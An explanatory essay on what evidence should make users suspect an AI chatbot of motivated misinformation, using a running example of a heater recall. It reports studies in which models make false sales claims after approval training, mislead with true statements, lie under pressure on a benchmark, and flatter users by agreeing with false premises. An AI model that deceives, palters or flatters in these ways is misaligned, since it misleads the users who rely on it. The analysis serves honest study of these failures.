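# What evidence should lead users to suspect an AI system of motivated misinformation

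## What is motivated misinformation, and how does it differ from an honest mistake?

Motivated misinformation is false or misleading output that occurs because it serves someone's aim, whether or not anyone intended the particular falsehood. The term applies to newspapers and salesmen as well as to AI chatbots. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce plausible new text, and such programs make honest mistakes. But the chatbot also belongs to a company with things to sell, and advertisers, governments and outsiders may want to influence its answers. A user who catches a false answer can rarely tell whether it came from a mistake or from one of these interests.

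An AI system's output can be false or one-sided for two reasons other than a motive. An honest error is a false output that serves no one's aim and comes from the limits of the system or its sources. An inherited skew is a one-sided tendency that the system picked up from its training text or human raters, without anyone choosing it to serve an aim.

Suppose a company makes both a chatbot and a space heater. A user asks the chatbot whether the company ever recalled the heater, and it says no, although there was a recall two years ago. The chatbot may have guessed because the recall notice appeared on only one obscure page. Its training text may have contained thousands of cheerful reviews of the heater and a single notice from a regulator, without anyone having arranged that imbalance. Or someone at the company may have told the chatbot to keep quiet about recalls. The answer is the same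 and helps the company in all three cases, but that benefit explains the answer only in the last. A false answer is therefore not motivated just because it happens to help the company. A fair test is whether the chatbot would have given the same answer about another company's heater.

### Where an agenda can enter

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they fit the model to an enormous body of text. Errors arise here even if the text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved this by tying the writing of true statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is true. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. Let $|V|$ be the number of possible true statements and $|E|$ the number of possible false ones, and label a statement true whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$.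 Then

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of falsehoods in what the model writes, err$_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the share of the pile that the labelling gets wrong, and δ measures miscalibration, which is normally small after pretraining. Where facts follow no pattern, the labelling does badly and the model must write falsehoods. In the standard example, birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the middle term is nearly zero. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts hallucinations (fluent, false outputs without adequate support) on at least a fifth of them. Asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three tries, and it is hard to see who would gain from those errors.

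This bound is uninformative for the heater question, "Was there a recall?", because that question has only one wrong answer, but it does apply to any date or model number the chatbot adds. Inherited skew also starts in pretraining. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work in which models relied on whether a statement occurred in their training text and neglected the premise they were given. A slogan repeated on thousands of pages may similarly influence a model more than one regulator's notice. The skew reflects an agenda when someone selects the text to serve a purpose, as when a developer drops critical reporting or a state censors the archive that developers later collect.

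In post-training, the next stage, developers adjust the model with feedback from people or from other models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of this grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. None of this requires anyone to intend to deceive. But whoever writes the raters' guidelines decides what the training rewards, and a rule against embarrassing the company could produce the heater denial even if no one wrote it into the guidelines.

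In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a small open model, Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that raters score highly. Here the training rewarded a shopper's immediate satisfaction. The assistant had a table of product features, while the shopper saw only prices. When the table showed that the cheapest item lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the share of replies claiming that the item had it rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% after. When the table left the feature blank, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The percentages are a poor guide to commercial assistants, because this was a small model in an artificial shop and the training rewarded good news. But they show that training for approval can lead a model to make misleading sales claims without a seller directing it.

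The operator, the business that deploys the chatbot, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, usually out of the user's sight. An outdated product list in the prompt causes an honest error. The prompt is also the easiest place to steer the system, which means shaping its answers so that users move toward a belief or choice someone else wants. Liang and colleagues tested something similar on larger commercial models, using prompts that made the assistant represent both the user and an institution with corporate interests. Claims without evidence rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those models are now old, and another language model did the grading, but such claims increased for every model tested.

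Many chatbots also search the web before they answer. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, uses this example to show a confident falsehood that Google never meant to spread. An outsider can exploit the same weakness on purpose by planting pages for chatbots to find. Paid placement differs from both because its aim is commercial from the start. The advertiser's copy may contain an innocent mistake, but it matters more whether the user can see that someone paid, because readers can discount a labelled advert, while a recommendation that hides the payment steers them.

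The aim behind a false answer may belong to the owner of the model, the operator, a sponsor, a state or an outsider. The owner and the operator are often different firms, and their interests can conflict. The aim may also belong to the system itself, since training can leave a model with a tendency that works like an aim, such as winning approval, even if nobody intended it. But Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that crediting the program with agency may shift blame away from the people who make and use it.

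### Can a machine be sincere?

A trustworthy informant must be competent, meaning likely to know, and sincere, meaning that it says what it believes. With a human speaker, an honest mistake is a failure of competence and a lie is a failure of sincerity. The sincerity condition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether the model believes anything.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the similarity between human and machine answers hides a deep difference in how each forms judgments. The Scientific American article makes a stronger claim, that there is little reason to connect a chatbot's outputs to any internal representation. That seems too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which a model's internal activations carried usable signals about whether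 its statements were accurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise. The researchers first put the model in a setting that makes a falsehood useful, such as drafting a press statement, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. A statement that contradicts the model's own neutral answer counts as a lie, while a neutral answer that is itself wrong counts as an inaccuracy. Across 1,500 examples, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The models all date from early 2025 or before, and the figures describe behaviour under pressure that the researchers designed.

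This gives "sincerity" a workable meaning for machines, which is that a model's assertions don't change when someone has a reason to want them changed. It also separates honesty from knowledge, which users tend to confuse, since a more knowledgeable model isn't necessarily more honest. But in many of these tests the pressure comes from the person who wrote the prompt, so the "lie" serves that person's aim and doesn't necessarily reveal an aim of the model's own.

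A model could also pass the test and still deliver motivated misinformation. If the company had removed every mention of the recall from the training text, the chatbot would deny the recall whether questioned neutrally or under pressure, like a press secretary who unknowingly repeats the boss's lie. What matters to a user is therefore the sincerity of the whole system of people and software behind the answer.

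### Indifference to truth, and the function of misleading

Philosophers have two accounts of how speech can mislead without a liar. One is in *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988), which contrasts the liar with the bullshitter. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter chooses words to suit a purpose and conceals that he doesn't care whether they are true. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to say more than they know, which fairly describes the situation of a model whose grading scheme gives no credit for a blank answer.

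The Scientific American article applies the label to everything a chatbot produces, including true statements. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, replies that this critique has implausible implications and that it is better to ask what the technology's function is. A simpler objection is that a label that fits every output cannot help anyone pick out the suspicious ones. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to truth more narrowly to RLHF, arguing that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". This is also an overstatement, since Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the techniques that have reduced hallucinations.

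It is more useful to treat indifference as a matter of degree. Liang and colleagues do this with what they call the Bullshit Index:

$$BI = 1 - |r|$$

where *r* is the correlation between the probability a model assigns to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. An honest but mistaken model scores near 0, because its claims follow its beliefs. A systematic liar also scores near 0, but with a negative *r*. A score near 1 means that claims and beliefs have come apart. Training for shopper satisfaction raised the index by about 0.29. The researchers' reading is that the model had not become much more confused about the products. It had become less committed to reporting what it had.

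In *What Is Disinformation?*, Fallis (2015) defines disinformation as misleading information that has the function of misleading, so its effect on the audience is not an accident. It can have that function because someone designed it to mislead, as with propaganda, or because its source systematically benefits from misleading others. For example, some birds and squirrels give alarm calls when no predator is near, then eat the food that other animals leave behind as they flee. The squirrel doesn't intend to deceive, but it keeps making false calls because they get it food.

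That example is close to the definition of motivated misinformation used here. Fallis compares being disinformation to being a genuine Van Gogh. A perfect copy would not qualify, because the property depends on where the thing came from. Frankfurt makes the same point about counterfeits. Users therefore can't tell from the text of the heater denial alone whether it is motivated misinformation, but they can tell from its history. The answer can also change over time. Fallis argues that if a source sees people being misled, has the chance to correct them and does nothing, the deception is no longer an accident. A denial that began as a guess becomes motivated once the company learns of it and leaves it alone because the denial helps sell heaters.

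Flattery of users, which researchers call sycophancy, is a borderline case. Suppose a heater was recalled, but a user writes, "They never recalled this heater, did they?" and the chatbot agrees. Raters may have preferred agreeable answers, and users may return more often to an agreeable chatbot, so the falsehood helps the company even though no one chose it. If the company keeps the behaviour because it keeps people engaged, the case looks like the squirrel's. If the raters' preference slipped in unnoticed and the company is trying to remove it, "inherited skew" is the better name. Users can't tell these two cases apart from a single flattering reply.

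Some philosophers would define disinformation without considering its origin. Simion and Kelp (2026), in *On Conceptual Disinformation*, hold that disinformation requires neither an intention nor a function to mislead, and they offer black-box AI as one of their cases. *Disinformation as weaponised ignorance* (2026) objects that a standard based purely on consequences is too broad, since it would include accurate science that happens to backfire, though it also finds that Fallis's account is hard to apply to sources that have no intentions. Judging by effects makes sense for measuring harm, but it doesn't help someone work out why a chatbot gave a false answer.

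### Structure instead of intent

There is a good case that users who suspect an agenda are usually wrong. Vidotto (2026), in *Plausibility, Persuasion, and Truth*, argues that chatbots seem designed to deceive because of a combination of ordinary features. Training favours plausible text, feedback rewards helpful and persuasive answers, and the sources over-represent whoever published and digitised the most. Readers then tend to assume that fluent prose is true. The main argument for this account is that it explains why different users get the impression of deceit on unrelated topics, whereas a plot would need a separate motive for each. Hayward (2021), in *Conceptualizing Disinformation*, notes that fact-checkers can identify a false claim by fairly straightforward research, but that showing an intent to deceive is much more difficult.

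This is a sound starting assumption, particularly for errors that help nobody. Shao cites a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, which led to legal trouble for the airline.

The account is weaker as a general verdict, because a structural cause can also be intentional when someone chose the structure. Vidotto concedes that a developer may choose a reward model deliberately without foreseeing its overall effect, and that a manipulator could pass off an agenda as technical bias. Vidotto also concedes that the distinction fails under authoritarian control, where officials choose the censored corpus even though chance determines the individual errors. In Vidotto's view, a company that knows its training trades accuracy for persuasion and continues without telling anyone can no longer call the result an accident. Shao's earlier *Beyond Misinformation*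 (2025) describes a milder mixture of intent and structure, in which developers with a public-spirited aim add guardrails against harmful stereotypes, and these lead the system to misrepresent real demographics in its images.

### Misleading without a false sentence

The chatbot could also have misled users without denying the recall, by praising the heater's safety features and leaving the recall out, declining to discuss product safety, or calling the recall a "voluntary upgrade programme". Fallis counts such cases as disinformation when it is no accident that they mislead. He cites a television advert in which Black Flag roach killer beat a rival product. Nothing on screen was literally false, but the roaches had been bred to resist the rival's poison.

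Liang and colleagues found that this kind of answer, called paltering because it misleads with true statements, can do more damage than an unverified claim. After the satisfaction training, the estimated harm from paltering to shoppers' choices grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their utility scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed near 0.55. The labels behind these estimates are unreliable, because a language model assigned them and human raters given the same task barely agreed with one another about which labels applied.

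Omission and refusal can also have innocent causes. The recall may be missing from the sources, or a filter meant for dangerous topics may catch the word "fire". Omissions and refusals are also easy to miss, because a fact-checker checking an answer line by line finds nothing to correct. In the MASK test, Ren and colleagues record evasions separately and do not count them as lies, so a chatbot that dodged every question about its owner's recalls would get a perfect honesty score.

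## How much does one false answer prove?

Suppose the user later finds the recall notice and learns that the chatbot's denial was false. How much the user should suspect the company depends on how common steering is and how often unsteered systems make the same mistake.

### From a false answer to a probability

Bayes' rule combines these two quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Let *S* be the hypothesis that someone steers the system on this topic, and let *E* be the evidence, here a false answer that favours the owner. Then

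$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\text{not }S\mid E)} \;=\; \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \text{not }S)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which should reflect how common steering is (its base rate). The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence is with steering than without it.

Suppose a user starts with a 2% suspicion that someone steers the chatbot's answers about the company's recalls. Suppose also that a steered system falsely denies a recall with probability 0.5, and an unsteered one with probability 0.05. Out of 1,000 such systems, 20 are steered and 10 of those deny the recall, while 980 are unsteered and 49 of those deny it. A false denial therefore raises the probability of steering from 2% to 10/59, or about 17%. Although a steered system is ten times as likely to deny the recall, most false denials come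 from unsteered systems because there are so many more of them. For the same reason, most alarms from an automated detector of steering will be false if steering is rare.

All of these inputs are made up, and changing the prior changes the result a lot. With a prior of 0.1%, the denial raises suspicion only to 1%. With a prior of 10%, suspicion rises to 53%, and with 30%, to 81%. Two people can therefore see the same screenshot, agree on how often chatbots make mistakes, and still reasonably disagree about whether the company is hiding something.

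The 0.5 is also doubtful. Anyone can look up a recall, so a careful company would rather have its chatbot change the subject than deny it. If steered systems told an outright falsehood only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the denial would raise suspicion from 2% to only about 4%.

Unsteered systems include some that inherited a skew from their training text, and a system skewed toward its owner behaves much like a steered one. Suppose a tenth of unsteered systems learned from text so full of praise for the heater that they deny the recall half the time. The average probability that an unsteered system denies the recall then rises from 0.05 to 0.095, and the user's suspicion of steering after a denial is about 10% instead of 17%.

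If the chatbot instead gets the heater's weight wrong, nobody benefits, so a steered system is about as likely as any other to make that mistake. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the suspicion stays near 2%. Some answers should reduce the suspicion. A steered system would seldom invent a recall. If it did so with probability 0.01, against 0.05 for an unsteered one, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2 and the suspicion would fall to 0.4%. If the chatbot had reported the real recall, the ratio would be 0.5/0.95 and the suspicion would roughly halve.

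### How often honest systems get things wrong

A false answer is stronger evidence of motivated misinformation if the system seldom makes honest mistakes, because the likelihood ratio divides by the honest error rate. Published error rates differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

*AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in six domains, which a language model generated from academic and industry sources. The scoring penalises wrong answers, so a model scores better by admitting ignorance than by guessing wrong. At the test's launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer to a difficult question than a correct one. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, out of all those it didn't answer correctly.

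The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis's 2026 standings are 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, and 12% and 13%, for two versions of G9v3.

A false answer from a chatbot that often guesses is mostly evidence of guessing and only weak evidence of steering. Suppose two unsteered chatbots each lack the right answer to a third of questions like the one about the recall. If the first guesses wrongly on 60% of those, a figure made up for this example, it gives a false answer 20% of the time. If the second guesses wrongly on 12%, as the better G9v3 model does, it gives one 4% of the time. With the same 2% prior and 0.5 probability of a false answer from a steered system, a false denial raises a user's suspicion to about 5% for the first chatbot and about 20% for the second.

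A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B is a tiny model, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the same test, at 67%. The test also measures recall on difficult questions, so a chatbot that searches the web before answering will have a different error rate.

A developer's revisions to its own figures can also change the calculation. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for its model GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies and 2% in one from about two hours later. The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. If Astra's rate were the chance of an innocent false denial, the revision would have raised the likelihood ratio from about 12 to 25.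 OpenAI's 2% is not comparable to the AA-Omniscience rates, because those rates leave out every question that the model got right.

In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, published *Introducing NewsBench*, which describes a test closer to ordinary use. The company gave four chatbots 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects, and AI judges graded the 12,542 responses for accuracy, neutrality and quality of sources. The company had adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About 30% of all responses contained at least one factual error. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok.

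Chatbots did worse on election questions. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers contained an error, and nearly 52% of Grok's did. The study also found that 90% of election answers failed, but that figure includes answers with a political lean or poor sources, so it isn't an error rate. The judges disagreed with experts one time in seven, which could distort an error rate as low as ChatGPT's 9%. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to review the underlying data.

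Even rough rates like these limit what an error can prove. The probability that a steered system makes an error can't exceed 1, so finding an error can multiply the odds of steering by at most 1 divided by the error rate of an unsteered system. If 36% of unsteered election answers contain some error, that maximum is 2.8, and a 2% suspicion can't rise above about 5%. At ChatGPT's 9% rate across all topics, the same suspicion can't rise above about 18%. These limits apply when all we know is that an answer contains an error. A particular falsehood that helps the owner is rarer in an unsteered system, so it can count for more.

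Many of the errors that Forum AI lists don't obviously benefit anyone. Stock prices were off by a few dollars, and Claude attributed two quotations from Adelita Grijalva to a congressman who had died months earlier. The company also saw no consistent bias in favour of the technology industry, though it gives only one example, a question about platforms' legal liability. This is modest evidence against a pro-industry agenda, and little evidence of how a chatbot treats its own maker's products.

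The rate of honest mistakes to expect also depends on the language of the question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 same-day news questions across six regions and languages. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions, but every system did worst in Hindi, where accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% elsewhere. Honest mistakes were therefore about twice as common in Hindi, so a false answer in Hindi is roughly half as strong as evidence of motivated misinformation.

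### Why repeated errors may count only once

The user might go on to ask the chatbot whether the heater ever caught fire and whether a regulator ever investigated it, and get two more false denials. It is tempting to multiply by 10 each time. Two denials would then take a 2% suspicion to 67%, and three to 95%. But multiplying in this way assumes that, whether or not someone steers the system, one error makes the next no more likely. For two errors the correct calculation is

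$$\frac{P(E_1\mid S)}{P(E_1\mid \text{not }S)}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1, S)}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{not }S)}$$

where the second fraction asks how surprising the second error is once the first has happened. If the chatbot never found the recall notice, it will probably get all three questions wrong, because the fire reports and the investigation are on the same missing page. Suppose a steered system that has denied the recall also denies the fires with probability 0.9, and an unsteered one does so with probability 0.6. The second denial then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the suspicion goes from 17% to 23%. Asking the same question again in different words adds even less.

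This is probably common with chatbots that search the web. In the study that Stanford HAI describes, failures to find the right source caused more than 70% of the errors. One bad page can also cause errors in every answer that draws on it.

Agreement between chatbots may also have a single cause. When Forum AI asked for a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made errors that exaggerated how unusual the United States is. Some errors overstated American costs, some understated costs abroad and some misread international benchmarks. Three competing companies are unlikely to share an agenda about childcare, so their models more plausibly inherited the skew from similar articles. Statistical tests can reveal more when applied to a large set of errors, but they also have to allow for shared causes.

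How the user came across an error matters too. If an honest chatbot answers 10,000 questions about its owner's products and gets 5% wrong, it will give 500 false answers, and some will flatter the owner. People share the most suspicious ones. A damning screenshot was almost certain to exist whether or not the company steers its chatbot, so its existence is weak evidence of steering, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An error the user found by asking an ordinary question is stronger evidence.

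### What a good record is worth

A long record of accurate answers can also be a poor guide to whether a source is trustworthy. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), an economics paper, models someone who must decide whether to trust a source whose motives are uncertain. The source can show that it is reliable only by what it does, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) summarises the model as having two types of source, a good type that always tells the truth and a bad type whose interests conflict sharply with the listener's. The bad type behaves like a friend at first and lies when it stands to gain the most.

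Suppose a lie about a small matter would gain the source $1, and a later lie about a large matter would gain it $100, provided the listener still trusts it. Lying now would risk the $100 to gain $1, so the source tells the truth about small things. Up to the large question, a friendly source and a hostile one have the same record, so that record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help the listener tell them apart. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), writing about sources of secret intelligence, describe building trust early and exploiting it later as the typical pattern in such models.

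In Sobel's model, the source knows the truth, so a false statement exposes it. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends the model to sources whose private information is unreliable, such as company insiders and financial gurus. An honest guru is sometimes wrong, so the public can't tell a deliberately distorted forecast from an honest mistake. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

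A small example shows how easily ordinary mistakes can hide deliberate ones. An honest guru is right 80% of the time. An opportunist has equally good information but announces the opposite of what it suggests whenever there is money in it, which is one time in ten, and so is wrong 26% of the time. A false forecast is only 1.3 times as likely from the opportunist as from the honest guru. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds of opportunism by 0.925, so four correct forecasts more than cancel the effect of one false one. Someone who only counted correct and false forecasts would need about 220 of them, on average, to gather evidence against the opportunist as strong as the likelihood ratio of 10 in the heater example. An opportunist who noticed the public's doubts could also forecast honestly for a while.

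Concern for reputation restrains a source, but perhaps less than people hope. Mathevet and colleagues study a sender who always wants the public to act, such as a health agency that would like people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. In the equilibria that are best for the sender, a sender with a very high reputation lies whenever the risk is low, and the public still believes it. This phase disappears as the sender becomes more patient, but even a very patient sender sometimes lies. If the risk is high 30% of the time, a very patient agency issues false warnings about 43% of the time when the risk is low. Half of its warnings are then true, which is just enough for people to keep following them. In this model, the public learns the truth after every round, whereas many users never find out whether a chatbot's answer was right.

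These models describe strategic people, but a chatbot company doesn't need to plan anything that elaborate. It has no reason to interfere with answers about recipes or capital cities, so even a company that steers its chatbot's answers about recalls will have a good record on everything else. Hundreds of correct answers about cooking are evidence that the chatbot is competent, but almost no evidence of whether it is candid about heaters. Users can judge sincerity only from answers where a falsehood would have benefited the company, especially where the company could have expected to get away with it.

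People also tend to try a new adviser on small matters before relying on it for large ones. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, show why good behaviour early in such a relationship is hard to interpret. In their model the person receiving the advice, not the adviser, has the hidden bias, but the incentive is similar. The biased party sometimes acts against its immediate interest while larger stakes lie ahead. The greater the possible conflict of interest, the smaller the stakes start and the faster they grow.

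Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. These restrictions would reduce what insiders can earn from a false announcement, without relying on anyone to catch the liars.

### When to check

A user doesn't have to settle whether the company is steering the chatbot before deciding what to do. Let *p* be the probability of steering, *L* the loss the user would expect from relying on a steered answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If the check is reliable, it is worth making when

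$$p \times L > c$$

Suppose that, after the false denial about the heater, the user asks about the company's electric blanket, and the chatbot replies that it has never been recalled. Checking the regulator's recall list takes ten minutes, which the user values at $3, and buying a recalled blanket would waste $60. At the original 2% suspicion, the expected loss from steering is $1.20, which is less than the cost of checking. At 17%, it is about $10, so the user should check. The expected loss equals the cost of checking when the suspicion is 5%.

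The rule leaves out honest errors, which would cost the user just as much. A 5% chance of an innocent mistake adds nearly $3 to the expected loss. Even with the original 2% suspicion of steering, the total is then about $4, which makes the check worthwhile before the user has caught the chatbot in a false answer. If the blanket could also start a fire, and a false answer would cost the user $5,000 on average, the 2% suspicion alone would make the expected loss $100. The user should then spend the ten minutes checking the regulator's list, however good the chatbot's record has been.

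## When do theories of testimony permit doubt about a speaker's sincerity?

Nobody can check everything they hear, so much of what people know about history, medicine and one another comes from testimony. In philosophy, testimony means anything one person tells another, not just statements in court. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs a reason to believe a speaker or may believe them until a reason for doubt appears.

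### Trust by default

David Hume held that we are justified in believing witnesses only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid objected that trust would then grow with experience, whereas it is strongest in young children. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern debate to Hume and Reid. Philosophers now call Reid's side anti-reductionism and Hume's side reductionism, because Hume's reduces the justification that testimony provides to perception, memory and inference.

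C. A. J. Coady, a leading anti-reductionist, treats testimony as an irreducible source of knowledge, similar in many ways to perception and memory (Metanexus, *The Epistemology of Testimony*). Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, quotes Tyler Burge's version of this view, that a person may accept any intelligible claim presented as true unless there are stronger reasons not to. Coady objects that reductionism would leave people with very little they could justifiably believe. To show that testimony is generally reliable without relying on testimony, someone would have to personally confirm a large sample of claims in history, medicine and biology. They couldn't just check one person's word against another's, because the second person's word would need checking too.

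Elizabeth Fricker, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), avoids this problem by requiring only that a listener have grounds for trusting a particular speaker on a particular subject and occasion. Testimony is too varied to have a single level of reliability. Friends, for example, report their own taste in music more reliably than they report politics. Fricker also thinks the listener has a duty to monitor the speaker for signs of untrustworthiness.

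The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* collects cases that are hard for each side. Reductionists have trouble with a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing nothing about the stranger. Anti-reductionists have trouble with anonymous bloggers, and with a notebook dropped by aliens that says, in apparent English, that tigers have eaten their friends. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but believing it would be gullible. Under Jennifer Lackey's compromise, the speaker must in fact be reliable, but the listener needs only enough reason to make relying on the speaker not irrational.

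Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot whether the company ever recalled a heater, and the chatbot says no. The user has no particular reason to doubt the answer. On Burge's principle, if it covers machines, the user is entitled to believe it. On Fricker's view, the user first needs grounds for thinking that this chatbot is reliable about its owner's recalls. On Lackey's view, even a careful user could still lack justification because of something the company did without the user's knowledge.

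None of these views entitles the user to conclude that the company is hiding something. On Fricker's view, the user withholds belief, as a traveller might when unsure of a stranger's directions. The traveller's doubt isn't evidence that the stranger is lying. That conclusion needs separate evidence, though people easily draw it just because they have no reason to trust what they are told.

Reductionists and anti-reductionists may also disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson argue that an anti-reductionist can require listeners to stay alert to warning signs, and their remaining disagreement with Fricker may be partly about labels, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some philosophers also limit default trust by subject. Cardiff University's *What type of deference to science do we owe each other?* treats default trust as less plausible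 for laypeople hearing public scientific claims than for everyday conversation. A company's chatbot describing the company's own heater is also very different from a friend reporting last night's score.

### What defeats trust

Both camps agree that a listener can lose the right to believe a speaker because of a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the listener's justification. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* follow Lackey in distinguishing two kinds. A psychological defeater is a doubt the listener has, while a normative defeater is a doubt the listener ought to have, given the evidence. A user who scrolls past a notice that advertisers pay for recommendations has a normative defeater, even if the user suspects nothing.

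A doubt can be a psychological defeater even if it has no good basis. If a user distrusts a company because of a baseless rumour, then on this account the user isn't justified in believing even its chatbot's accurate answers, although the rumour is no evidence against the company. Unfounded suspicion can therefore deprive people of knowledge they could otherwise have had.

A defeater can undermine a speaker's competence or sincerity, and the difference matters to anyone worried about motives. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of passing cars. The driver then looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, which undermines the speaker's competence and makes every description worthless as evidence. Suppose instead that the driver sees a car dealer paying the speaker for each admiring remark about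 one brand. The speaker's descriptions of other brands are still usable, and a complaint about the dealer's brand is more believable than before.

Doubts about competence and doubts about sincerity also differ in the heater case. If the chatbot's product data are two years old, the user should doubt whatever it says about recent recalls. If the company has told it not to disclose recalls, the user should doubt it when it denies a recall but can believe it when it admits one. A general worry that "AI makes things up" is a competence defeater, so by itself it gives no grounds for suspecting a motive.

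People can sometimes learn from an insincere speaker. In one of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher teaches evolution accurately from textbooks, and her pupils seem to gain knowledge even though she doesn't believe what she is saying. Sincerity is valuable because it usually connects a speaker's words to the speaker's evidence, but here the textbooks connect the teacher's words to the evidence instead.

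### Vigilance

People may be less gullible than is often assumed. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim that humans have cognitive mechanisms for guarding against both accidental and intentional misinformation. Without these mechanisms, they argue, people might not benefit from depending so heavily on communication.

Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, uses research on lie detection to argue that monitoring speakers is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. In much of that research, however, people try to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour, while listeners can often also draw on what they know of the speaker's position. Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, replies to a later article by Michaelian that speakers are honest largely because listeners are on guard. If so, the fact that most speakers are honest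 doesn't show that monitoring them is pointless.

If Sperber is right, the level of honesty that makes default trust sensible can change, and we can't assume that a new kind of speaker will be as honest. A heater company would risk little by denying recalls if no one looked them up. But a few users who check and publish what they find can protect many others.

### How a novice can judge an expert

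Goldman considers a harder case, in which two experts disagree and the listener knows too little about the subject to judge between them. Suppose the chatbot says the heater's thermostat is safe and an independent engineer says it overheats. Goldman lists five sources of evidence the listener can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of the experts by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

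A novice who can't follow the technical arguments can still notice that one side answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may only indicate a skilled debater or a well-coached witness. Chatbots reply quickly and smoothly even when they are wrong.

A second source's agreement, like a repeated error, adds evidence only if it is at least partly independent of the first. The second source must be more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted followers don't meet this condition, however many there are, and neither does a second chatbot that repeats the same press release.

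Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can see who was right. To test sincerity, though, the only useful answers are those where the speaker would have benefited from saying something false.

Of the items on the list, interests and biases bear most directly on motive. Goldman argues that if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that the other is, and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the second expert more. The biased expert needn't be lying, since someone who regularly testifies for the defence has a financial reason to give strong testimony and may come to believe it. Goldman adds that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. This helps chatbot users,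 who usually know whose chatbot they are using.

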